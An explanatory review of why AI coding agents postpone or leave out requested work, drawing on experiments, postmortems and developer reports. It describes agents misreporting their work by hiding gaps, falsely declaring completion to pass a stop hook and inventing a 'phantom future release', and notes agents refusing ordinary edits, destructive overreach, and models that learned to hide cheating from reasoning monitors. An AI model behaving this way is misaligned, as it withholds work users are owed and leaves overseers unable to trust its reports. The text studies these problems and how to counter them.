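Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour in their own long-running agents. Summarising the older part of the conversation didn't reliably stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so they had to start a new agent with an empty context window and notes from the previous one. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour "was gone" when they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gets the same token updates, so the updates alone don't make a model stop early. However, Ryan Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often finished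 just before its context ran out, so the behaviour may have persisted on the very large tasks he gave it.

Developers can now set a token budget for a whole task on some Claude models, and the model sees a countdown of what remains. The mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that if the budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, cut it down aggressively or stop early with a partial result. It also described a bookkeeping mistake that makes the countdown fall too fast, so that Claude wraps up while it still has budget left. This resembles what Cognition saw, but here the cause of the wrong number is known. The countdown can't explain deferral in Claude Code, though, because the current version of *Task budgets* says Claude Code doesn't support it.

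### Experiments on limits and budgets

Two groups of researchers have tested parts of this idea under more controlled conditions. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 12 disks need at least 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. Other models then read the six models' reasoning and flagged any claim that the task was too long to complete.

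The share of failures that came with such a claim ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with. Anthropic does not list Sonnet 3.7 among the models that receive token updates, so a model can evidently give up for lack of room without being shown a token count.

Models that made these claims overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues think the overestimates lead models to give up. But they asked for the estimates only after the models had answered, so a model may have given up for some other reason and then overestimated.

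They also trained a small open model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. On puzzles with seven disks, such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two puzzles in 30, up from one. Most of the complaints therefore probably came up on puzzles that the model couldn't have solved anyway, so a complaint about lack of space may really reflect a lack of ability.

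In the other experiment, described in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had agents repair programs, cut them off at a fixed number of tokens, and told only some of them about the limit. The others got an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo. Agents told about the limit fixed 57.9% of the programs, compared with 60.7% for the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing a countdown on every turn also made little difference. The success rate was 58.0% with the countdown and 58.7% with a neutral line instead.

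The researchers also told some agents about a limit without enforcing it, which is closer to Cognition's situation. These agents seem to have ignored the limit. They were told they had 1,532 tokens but used 9,281 on average, and they fixed slightly more programs than agents told nothing about a limit.

This is good evidence that a displayed budget doesn't make every model stop early, but it's a poor test of deferral. The models were small, and each task was to repair a single function, so there were no separate tests or documentation to postpone. The harness also kept asking for new attempts, so an agent couldn't end the run by saying the rest could be done later.

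Under the same limit, agents with the irrelevant sentence did 7.2 percentage points better than agents with no extra sentence. So if a team tries to reduce deferral by adding "always finish the task" to the prompt and sees an improvement, the content of the sentence may not be the reason.

### When the agent loses track of the task

The harness also controls what stays in the agent's context, which can affect when the agent stops. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 entered the separate charges on hotel bills into accounting software. It completed 71% of the bills with the full history in context, 79% with only its last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls plus a short summary of earlier steps.

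Early stops followed a different pattern. The agent stopped early 9 times with the full history, 18 times with only the last five calls and 3 times with the summary. So an emptier context window doubled the early stops unless the agent also had a record of what it had done. Without that record, it presumably stopped because it no longer knew which charges were left.

*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that search agents built on Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM gave up early less often when a trained context manager kept track of requirements, progress and earlier attempts. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell as tasks got longer, and it fell faster when the researchers limited the context.

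An agent that has forgotten it needs to write documentation can't say it will do so later, so forgetting explains silent omissions better than deferrals. Cognition's case may explain deferrals better, because the agent there apparently knew that work remained and thought it had no room to do it.

### Less effort, lost reasoning and a word limit

Reasoning effort could directly affect when an agent stops. Anthropic's effort setting controls tool calls as well as thinking and text, so at lower effort the agent may stop requesting tools sooner, which ends the run.

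In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem that attributes the problems to three changes to the product.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
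| A new instruction limited the length of messages | April 16 to 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

These problems did not affect Anthropic's service for developers who build their own products, which offered the same models during the same period.

Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting could have contributed to the deferrals counted in the Laurenzo audit. Her team's stop hook had finished counting excuses by the time the bug appeared on March 26, and the word limit came three weeks after the bug. The lower effort setting started four days before the first recorded excuse, but the hook may not have existed before that excuse, and the number of files read per edit had already fallen sharply in February.

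Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that Claude Code had switched on February 9 to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think. This earlier change fits the fall in file reading better than the effort change, which he dated to March 3, a day before the date given in the postmortem. He also objected to part of the audit, saying that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's thinking from users, which could make the thinking look absent from their saved logs. He advised users who wanted more thorough work to raise the effort setting.

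A commenter who claimed to have written the audit and linked to the stop hook replied that the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. If so, neither of Cherny's changes can fully explain it. Another user said they had not had a "terrible session" since choosing maximum effort, but a third got a makeshift solution at that setting after more than half an hour of thinking. A fourth described similar shortcuts from Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot, where Claude Code's defaults don't apply.

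InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes. That may be true of the overall drop in quality, but two of the causes came too late to explain the excuses the hook counted. Anthropic also measured general quality, not deferral, so the match between lower effort and the excuses at most suggests a link.

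The word limit, "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail", could also affect what agents disclose. An agent that has skipped the tests and the documentation may use up those words describing what it did build, and so leave out the unfinished work instead of reporting it as deferred. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks without noticing any harm, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. An effect on disclosure would have been even easier to miss.

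### Instructions that favour doing less

Products also come with standing instructions that users rarely see. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes some of Claude Code's older ones, which told the agent to "default to writing no comments" and not to create planning or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic added such rules because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments.

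An agent could easily stretch these rules into a reason to leave requested work undone, though they don't tell it to do that. In the passphrase example, an agent that has read several warnings against comments and extra documents might decide that the documentation can wait, even though the user asked for it. Anthropic's staff read records of their own sessions and found requests that reached the model with both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

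Anthropic now says it was "overconstraining" Claude Code. For newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, it removed more than 80% of the standing instructions, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If the old instructions had caused a lot of unfinished work, removing them should have improved the results, but Anthropic didn't report an improvement. Its evaluations may have been unable to detect one, since tests of code often don't detect missing documentation.

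Some claims about hidden instructions are more dramatic but have less support. In the Hacker News discussion, one person quoted the line "Return the simplest working solution. No over-engineering." without making clear where it came from. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who claimed that Claude Code still had instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the word limit.

rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* blames a malware warning that Claude Code reportedly attached to every file it read. The warning ended with an order to refuse to improve the code, without repeating that this applied only to malware. In one user's report, three of five subagents refused to edit code after reading files, while the other two finished. The blogger thinks that Opus 4.7, which follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, obeyed the order as written. Anthropic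 has not confirmed this. Also, an agent that says it isn't allowed to continue is refusing the work, not postponing it. But the theory would be easy to test by removing the warning and rerunning the same tasks.

Instructions to keep going don't always work either. In the hotel experiment, Lodha and colleagues told GPT-5 to continue without interruption until it had entered every charge. It still paused to ask questions, and because nobody was there to answer, it completed only 8% of the bills. It completed 71% after they added a second model to play the user. That model answered GPT-5's questions but also reminded it to check that it was finished, so the answers may account for only part of the gain.

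### Why a trigger is not an origin

A setting can trigger a tendency that it did not create. Sonnet 4.5 finished more of its work when its context window appeared larger, so the window's apparent size was a trigger. But Opus 4.5 did not stop early in the harness where Sonnet 4.5 had, so the two models must have learned to respond differently to the same situation.

In a smaller example from the Hacker News discussion, a user said that after Claude learned of his deadline by accident, it began to write things like "we only have N days left, let's put this aside for now". Knowing the deadline may have prompted the excuse, but a model could just as well respond by working faster, so something in its training must have made postponement a likely response.

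A model may stop early when space seems short because it imitates people who drop tasks as a deadline approaches. It may also have learned to do so in training, either because it lost all credit if it ran out of room in the context window or because the training was meant to teach it to pace itself. All of these would produce the same behavior, so Cognition's workaround doesn't show which explanation is right.

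As with imitation, developers could look for the source of the habit by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. They would give each version the same half-finished coding session and change only the number of tokens it appears to have left. If a low number made only the versions trained with reinforcement learning stop, the habit would have come from that stage, but if earlier versions stopped too, it would have begun earlier in training.

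## Restraint and difficulty as rival explanations

Coding agents also do too much, so developers keep telling them to stay within the request. A model may then read the request too narrowly and treat requested work as "out of scope". The popular explanation of deferral omits this possibility. It also omits the simplest one, that an agent postpones part of a task because it can't do it.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

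*Wink* (2026) sorts hundreds of agent runs that users of an AI code editor had marked "Dislike", and unrequested changes are common enough to have their own category. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59% of coding cases and created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. These are the study's highest rates, so most agents will have done better. Some overreach is also dangerous. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes engages in "reckless or destructive actions".

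AI companies now publish instructions that developers can paste into their products to keep coding agents from doing work nobody requested. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and build in unrequested flexibility, and suggests telling them to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to skip new tests unless the user requests them, the project requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss.

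One of these instructions is almost a request to defer work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends telling the model to leave alone any old bug it finds, or any behaviour the task doesn't mention, and "report it as a follow-up in your summary". Anthropic found that this greatly reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success.

The instruction covers only work that the user didn't ask for. But if an agent mistook the passphrase documentation for an extra, it would leave it out and report it as a follow-up, which would look the same as a deferral. Unlike imitation or incomplete tests, this mistake would explain both why the agent stopped and how it described the missing work. Anthropic apparently saw the risk, because the same instruction ends by requiring the model to implement everything in the task completely.

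This explanation has two problems. First, these are instructions for developers to add, and they don't show what the companies reward in training. Second, agents also defer work that is plainly part of the request. A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly had told Claude that every outstanding fix must go into the current release. Claude proposed leaving some for the next version and accurately quoted his rule against this in the same message, so it is very unlikely to have mistaken those fixes for extras.

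### When the right change is no change

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether agents know when to act, in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 real bug reports from Python projects, each paired with code in which the bug was already fixed. The agent only had to notice this and leave the code alone, though it could add tests or documentation without penalty.

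Five models, each running in its maker's own product, changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. More reasoning effort made no significant difference. When told to reproduce the bug first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the code about as often as before, and GPT-5.4 mini changed it more often.

It did help to add an instruction that if the bug was gone, the agent should report that and make no changes. When Sonnet had to reproduce the bug first, it identified the bug as already fixed about 80% of the time, with or without this instruction. But with it, unwanted changes fell from 34.5% to 19.5%. Sonnet had often identified that the work was done and edited the code regardless, apparently because it had not been told that doing nothing would count as success. In *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), the engineer Mark Little similarly says of AI in general that inaction "has to be designed in".

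Gloaguen and colleagues then tried the same instruction on 150 bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. Here the agent did need to change the code.

| Mistake | Model | Given the bug report alone | Also told to make no changes if the bug is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code that was already correct | Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 19.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 11.5% |
| Left broken code unchanged | Sonnet 4.6 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
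| | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 93.6% |

An instruction that made agents more restrained when they should have done nothing also made them more passive when they should have acted. This is the best available evidence that restraint can extend to necessary work. But it comes from an instruction, and a model could learn a more precise rule in training. The agents also weren't deferring anything, as they presumably thought the failed fix had worked.

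The table also shows that the same agent can make unnecessary changes and miss necessary ones. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited 35% of the programs that needed no change and 29% of those that did. The comparison is rough because the second group contains harder bugs, but whether Sonnet made a change had little to do with whether one was needed. An agent that is bad at judging when a change is needed will make both mistakes, and pushing it towards action or restraint mostly reduces one by increasing the other.

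That may be why companies keep publishing advice both on restraining models and on making them persist. In 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* told developers to control the model's eagerness, while its guide to GPT-5.1 said that it can help to stress persistence and completeness. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 warns about both unrequested fixes and the model ending its turn with "Next, I'll …" instead of doing the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model adds steps nobody requested. Yet the newsletter The Product Compass complains that Opus 5 stops to ask about obvious steps, and that it ended work with "want me to also update the documentation?" five times in one session.

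### Why a general preference for inaction doesn't fit

Some people connect deferral with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, where following a rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did. Two further experiments, one with everyday dilemmas, gave the same result. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

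That sensitivity to wording is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's answers as its settled preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They were criticising earlier research, but their criticism applies to any study that interprets answers this way.

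Even if the bias toward inaction is real, it explains deferral poorly. The chatbots were advising on a single choice, while an agent that defers documentation has often just written several hundred lines of code. A general preference for inaction should also have made agents good at leaving fixed bugs alone.

The O'Reilly article resolves the conflict by distinguishing moral questions, where models prefer inaction, from coding, where they prefer action. This fits the results for bugs that were already fixed, but not for half-fixed bugs, which agents left alone more than 70% of the time even though these were also coding tasks.

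In *The peril of laziness lost* (2026), Bryan Cantrill of the computer company Oxide makes nearly the opposite complaint to the one about deferral. He starts from an old joke by Larry Wall, creator of the Perl programming language, that laziness is one of a programmer's virtues. Cantrill argues that because people's time is limited, they think hard about how to keep a program simple and save themselves work later. "Work costs nothing to an LLM," he writes, so a model will keep adding code. He mentions a programmer who boasted of producing 37,000 lines a day with AI, while all of DTrace, a tool for analysing running systems, has about 60,000. Somebody who examined the programmer's website found that a single page load included several sets of testing code and eight versions of the same logo.

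Cantrill is describing a different kind of laziness. An agent can write three functions where one would do and still skip the documentation, because neither requires it to think about how to simplify the program. His claim that work is no burden to a model is also too strong, since training that penalizes long attempts could teach it to behave as if work were a burden.

Extra work isn't always wasted, either. *Done, But Still Working* examines a rule that stops an agent once the project's tests have passed twice. After that point, SWE-agent changed its code again in 40% of runs, and stopping it would have lowered its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more than they repaired, and stopping raised the success rate by 0.9 points. A developer who wants more restraint would have to check whether their agent's later changes help or hurt.

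### Telling inability from unwillingness

An agent may also write "this can follow later" because it has tried and failed, or because it expects to fail. Ryan Greenblatt's remark that agents tend to skip the harder parts fits this explanation. So does feedback reported in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, in which early testers said the model finishes complex tasks where previous Sonnet models would stop short. But a more capable model has also been trained differently, which may explain the change instead, and a company chooses which feedback to publish.

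Difficulty is a poor explanation for the passphrase example, since an agent that can build the feature can almost certainly describe it in a few paragraphs. It also can't explain the skipped files in OverclaimBench, where the agents were able to do everything the prompt asked.

To test whether the agent deferred the work out of restraint or because it was too difficult, a researcher could save the code as it stood at that point, start ten new sessions from it with the same model, and request only the missing part. Success in nine sessions would mean the agent was able to do it, while success in only one would mean the part was probably too hard.

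A new session changes more than the size of the request, because the agent also starts with an empty context window and may lose useful knowledge of the code. The researcher should therefore also continue the original session with "now write the tests". If the agent succeeds in new sessions but fails in the old one, the state of the old session probably caused the failure. If it succeeds in both, it could have done the work when it stopped. That still doesn't prove it was unwilling, because it may have underestimated its own ability.

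The researcher would also need to measure how often agents succeed at the parts they didn't defer. If difficulty causes deferral, agents should fail more often at the deferred parts when each part is requested alone. If they succeed nine times in ten at both kinds, they must be choosing what to defer on some other basis.

Gloaguen and colleagues' half-fixed bugs come closest to this test. Sonnet resolved 27.3% of them when it started without the failed fix, but only 8.7% with the failed fix in place. The drop seems to come from not trying rather than from failing, because with the failed fix in place Sonnet changed the code in only 29.3% of runs and succeeded in about 30% of those, roughly its rate without the failed fix. For GPT-5.4 mini, the same two success rates were about 23% and 24%.

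This suggests that most of the drop came from agents not attempting a repair, although they may have attempted only the easier ones. But Sonnet failed to fix nearly three-quarters of these bugs even from a clean start, so most of the bugs it left alone were probably too hard for it. Incomplete work can involve both restraint and difficulty, and we can't tell from a single deferral which one mattered.

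If an agent really can't do something, "later" is misleading, because the same model will probably fail again. The agent would be more useful if it said what it tried and where it got stuck, so that the user could give the work to a person or a stronger model.

### When putting work off is reasonable

Teams often split work into several PRs because reviewers can check small changes more easily. An agent also sometimes has to stop and go back to the user. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 accepts four reasons for this: a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision only the user can make, and an irreversible or destructive action. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 says that if one part is blocked, the agent should finish the rest and state exactly what it left out and why, because reducing the task is "the user's call, not yours".

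A TODO comment can also be useful even if nobody acts on it. In *TODOs aren't for doing*, Alpert (2025) describes a comment noting that a button causes an error if a user clicks it three times. Fixing this may never be worth the time, but the next programmer learns from the comment that the author knew about the problem. Alpert agrees that somebody should track a TODO if next week's launch will fail without the second half of the file. An agent's "TODO: write the tests you asked for" should be tracked too, because the user requested that work.

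The programming language Bosque goes further by including syntax for unfinished code. *A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) describes a function that converts a weather forecast from Fahrenheit and inches to metric units. The programmer hasn't written the code yet, so they put a "hole", written `?_`, in its place. The hole can include the expected types of input and output, a description, examples, and conditions that the result must meet, such as leaving out rainfall when it is zero.

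When the program reaches the hole, the system first looks for an example that matches the input. If there is none, an AI agent either produces a suitable result or writes the missing function, and the system can ask the user when it isn't confident. Unlike an ordinary TODO, a hole specifies precisely what is missing and triggers the work when somebody needs it. Marron and Barr describe a vision and don't measure how often the generated code is right. They also hope that holes will provide "tasteful" examples for training future agents, which might imitate this better way of postponing work.

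### Four questions for any postponement

To judge a particular case, a user can ask whether they requested the postponed part, whether the agent gave a reason that somebody can check, whether they agreed to the delay, and whether the remaining work is recorded where someone will act on it.

| Case | Requested? | Checkable reason? | User agreed? | Recorded where someone will act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
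| Passphrase tests left for "a follow-up PR" | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same tests, after the agent asks "now or in a second PR?" | Yes | Yes, the code has no test setup | Yes | Only if someone opens a task for the second PR |
| Fixes moved to the next version in the O'Reilly case | Yes | No, there was no deadline | No, he had ruled it out | No, he hadn't planned that version |
| A comment about the triple-click error, found during other work | No | Yes, anyone can click three times | Not needed | Not needed |

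If the answer to the first question is no, the agent has only made a suggestion, which the user can ignore. If the answer is yes, the other three questions all matter, because a good reason doesn't help much if everyone forgets the work, and a carefully written ticket doesn't make up for dropping something the user wanted now.

An agent that works overnight can't get the user's agreement before it stops, so it should finish everything that doesn't depend on the missing part. It should put the gap and the reason for it at the top of its report, where the user will see them before accepting the change.

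## What happens when agents are told to finish, or asked why they did not

Developers usually respond to deferral by forbidding it, and what the agent does next is some evidence of why it deferred. If it had forgotten part of the request, a reminder should help. If it keeps stopping early but gives a new reason each time, those reasons probably aren't why it stops. Much of this evidence is weak, though, because developers tend to change several things at once and rarely run the same task without those changes.

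### A rule that the agent quoted and broke

The developer in the O'Reilly case was building an open-source tool that finds bugs. One Claude agent planned the work, gave instructions to a second agent and reviewed the results. The developer had no deadline and had decided to put every outstanding fix in the current release. But the planning agent proposed moving a few leftover items to a next version that he hadn't planned. He refused, and it made the same proposal twice more.

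This went on for weeks while he restated the rule more and more bluntly. When he had Claude search roughly six weeks of his chats, it found more than a dozen attempts to postpone work against his instructions. In five of them, the rule was stated in the same conversation.

The agent began calling postponed items "carry-forward". When he asked what that meant, it admitted to "inventing a phantom future release to defer work into". Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. It admitted the habit again, but the next morning it proposed releasing the tool with seven known bugs listed for later, citing his own rule and claiming that the alternative would be "silent" deferral.

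In one message the agent quoted the rule accurately while proposing to break it, so forgetting can't explain this. The second agent had its own fresh context, yet it once offered deferral as one of three options while noting that the rule allowed only the other two, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation either.

The arguments may even have made the planning agent postpone more work, because weeks of messages about what could or couldn't wait for version 1.5.7 gave it many examples of such talk to imitate. The developer could have tested this by giving a new agent the same backlog and rule without the earlier arguments.

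He also banned the agent from ending messages with questions that began "want me to", but he replaced the ban within a day, so it was hardly tested. Claude had predicted that it would switch to other wording, such as "your call", and he had already seen it drop one term for deferral and find another.

His next rule defined a finished state. After completing work, the agent should stop at "done", without proposing next steps, announcing work for a future version or leaving an action waiting for approval. Over hundreds of turns of planning, code review and writing, the old endings did not come back. Wendi Soto, a security researcher, had independently written nearly the same rule. But there was no comparison group, and neither of them could tell how much of the result was due to the rule rather than their own habit of preventing the problem. In a parallel project, he had already seen the same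 pressure appear somewhere the rule didn't cover.

He also judged the rule by how messages ended, and didn't report how many of the requested fixes the agent completed. An agent could obey most of the rule by skipping the tests and writing "done". The rule does tell the agent to take any obvious next action, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Soto thinks the agent invents a future release to avoid leaving items open. If so, moving an item to "later" clears the list just as doing the work would. A harness can encourage this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), for example, suggests telling the agent to end each turn with every item on the plan "completed or explicitly canceled/deferred", with a brief reason for anything left over. That instruction was for a different company's model, so it can't explain the O'Reilly case. But an agent that follows it can postpone the tests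 and still end its turn as instructed.

### Banned phrases and their replacements

Rajiv, who runs an open-source AI tool, built a more elaborate defence against such phrases. In *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure*, he describes three agents that each had seven things to build. They stopped because they hit a time limit, and reported that they had "stalled with substantial progress". One had written 2,700 lines of code, but a test file and the whole web panel were missing. The time limit does not explain why their reports made the gaps sound minor.

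Rajiv keeps a list of suspicious phrases, grouped into timing ("for now"), design ("backward compatible"), completion ("out of scope") and permission ("your call?"). One hook checks the instructions for each subagent and blocks any that contain a listed phrase. A stop hook checks the final message, but only logs what it finds.

The first hook once blocked a set of instructions containing "for now". Rajiv rewrote them, and the subagent did the job properly on the first attempt. As he points out, nobody knows what it would have done with the original instructions. For the three stalled jobs, he compared the code with the request, which would have found the gaps whatever words the agents had used. He then sent out the missing work in batches of no more than five items, and the agents completed it.

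He writes that his list can't keep up with the agents, because an agent forbidden to write "for now" will write "in the interim". He gives no counts, but we would expect this from a model that chooses among likely continuations. If a ban makes some continuations less likely, others must become more likely, and finishing the work is only one of those. The table shows an invented example of an agent that has reached the point where it could write the passphrase tests.

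| What the agent does next | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the tests with a banned phrase | 50% | 0% |
| Postpones them in other words | 10% | 20% |
| Stops without mentioning them | 15% | 30% |
| Writes the tests | 25% | 50% |

The agent would still leave the tests unwritten half the time, and it would hide the gap twice as often as before, though someone checking a log of banned phrases might think the problem had gone. The example assumes that the ban makes every other option more likely by the same proportion. A real agent might switch mostly to synonyms, since they fit the same place in the message, and then the ban would achieve even less.

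Researchers at OpenAI saw a similar shift during training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to stop writing about such plans but often went on cheating. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have overestimated its improvement. They therefore advised developers against strongly rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning during training.

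Deferral differs from cheating, and a message to the user differs from reasoning. A training penalty also changes the model itself, while a rule in a prompt works only while the model can see it. But if a company penalised phrases like "follow-up PR" in training, its agent might well learn to leave out the tests without saying so, and users would lose the one warning they had. A safer grader would deduct marks for the missing tests, and more if the agent hid the gap.

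### Checklists, reviewers and a promise to finish

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used stronger measures on his large unsupervised tasks. He first gave Claude Opus 4.5 written instructions to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often did not follow them. He then made it go through a checklist before finishing, which helped somewhat. Requiring it to start a second agent to review the work helped more.

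The agent often responded to these checks with excuses, such as calling missing work a future task or citing time constraints that didn't exist. If it had a budget, it used that as a reason to stop, so Greenblatt thinks it helps to set budgets higher than he otherwise would. He also began avoiding any wording that implied the agent should hurry. When the checklist revealed several problems, the agent tended to fix some and skip the remaining steps, until he made it restart the checklist each time.

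He also needed a stop hook to make the agent follow the checklist at all. The hook let the agent finish only after it wrote a set sentence saying, roughly, that it had completed the task thoroughly and gone through the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

These measures had drawbacks. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps, but without one it still skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist plus a planning agent that splits up the work, reviews the results and adds a new task for anything missing. He says this mostly solves the problem but makes the work slower and more bloated. He estimates that measures tailored to the worst problems he saw resolved one aspect of them by about 80% and a related aspect by about 50%, though he had no comparison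 group.

His final set-up got agents to do much of the work they had skipped, which is evidence against inability as the main cause. The excuses also kept changing while the agent kept trying to end the task, which suggests that they didn't cause the stops. We would expect this from an agent that had learned to seek apparent success, but an agent that had learned from people how to justify stopping might give much the same excuses.

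### Letting another model decide

Anthropic has used explicit definitions of "done" to keep agents working. Its *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a harness in which the first agent writes a comprehensive list of features, partly so that later agents don't consider the project complete too early. In a later Anthropic harness, one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree on what will count as finished. For one part of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

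An engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for the game maker. The game didn't respond to the controls in the single agent's program, but he could play it in the harness's version. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much, and its planning agent had expanded the request into 16 features. With one example and so many differences, we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed.

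The engineer reported that in early runs the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. He had to revise its instructions several times before he found its judgements reasonable. So an agent can excuse unfinished work even when the work isn't its own, which suggests that such excuses don't come only from a wish to stop working.

Later, the builder used Opus 4.6 to make a music program. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing, and that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. The builder was still liable to leave features as stubs when nobody checked its work. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably by itself. It was most useful near the limit of what the model could do, so difficulty plays some role in whether work is left unfinished.

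Claude Code's /goal command is a simpler version of this. Anthropic explains that if users define success themselves, Claude doesn't have to decide what is "good enough" and possibly stop too soon. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the model that checks the goal can also mark it as impossible. Since that model has access only to the conversation, Anthropic advises users to choose a measurable result and state how Claude should prove it. In the passphrase example, "all the tests pass" would be a poor goal because the agent could meet it without writing new tests. A better goal would require new tests for right and wrong passphrases, a passing run of those tests, and the text of the new documentation in the conversation.

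The /goal command also limits how long an agent can keep replying to the checker without making progress. If the agent uses no tools for several turns in a row, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user, though the work may still be unfinished. Anthropic has published no figures on how often /goal prevents early stops or how often an agent persuades the checker that a goal is impossible.

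### Prompts that tell the agent to keep going

Telling an agent to persist is much easier. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends telling the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request. OpenAI combined this instruction with two others, to look things up instead of guessing and to plan before each action. Together, the three raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests to grade the fixes, by close to 20%.

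OpenAI compared scores with and without the reminders but didn't publish a result for the persistence reminder alone. It reports that asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, so the other two reminders may account for most of the gain, though the effects may not simply add up. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have tested a placebo, such as the irrelevant sentence that improved results in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues. Because the benchmark grades bug fixes with tests, the gain is weak evidence of whether the agent would write requested documentation.

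OpenAI says the reminders turn the model from a "chatbot-like state" into an agent that continues by itself. A chatbot should answer and then wait, and a model trained largely on conversations may do the same halfway through a programming job. OpenAI's sample prompt also told the model to carry out any action it announced before ending its turn. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some early stops happen because it is unclear to the model whose turn it is, and one sentence in the prompt can make that clear.

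The problem continued after GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* repeats the reminder and also suggests raising the reasoning effort. Later in 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1 could still end long tasks too early. It said developers could correct this with a prompt, but gave no figures to show how well that worked. Such prompts can't fully solve the problem, since Greenblatt's agents often ignored similar instructions and the O'Reilly developer's agent broke a rule it had just quoted.

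### An early test of placeholders

The clearest comparison, and one of the oldest, comes from Aider, an open-source coding tool. In late 2023, its developers were trying to stop GPT-4 Turbo from writing comments like "include original method body" in place of code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the 89 tasks they built, which tended to provoke such comments. In each, the model had to move a long piece of code out of the class that contained it, without changing what the code did.

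The model first wrote its edits as blocks of text to find and replace. When it instead wrote them as a "unified diff", a standard list of removed and added lines that programs can read, its score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell from 12 to 4. An older version of GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59% with the same change.

Aider's explanation is that a diff is text for a program, so the model is less likely to leave informal instructions for a human reader. This fits well with the idea that the model imitates people, who often write "the rest stays the same" to each other but can't do so in a file that a program has to apply. However, the model solved about 36 more tasks with the new format, while only 8 fewer tasks had placeholder comments in their solutions. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps that more of the edits worked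 when Aider applied them.

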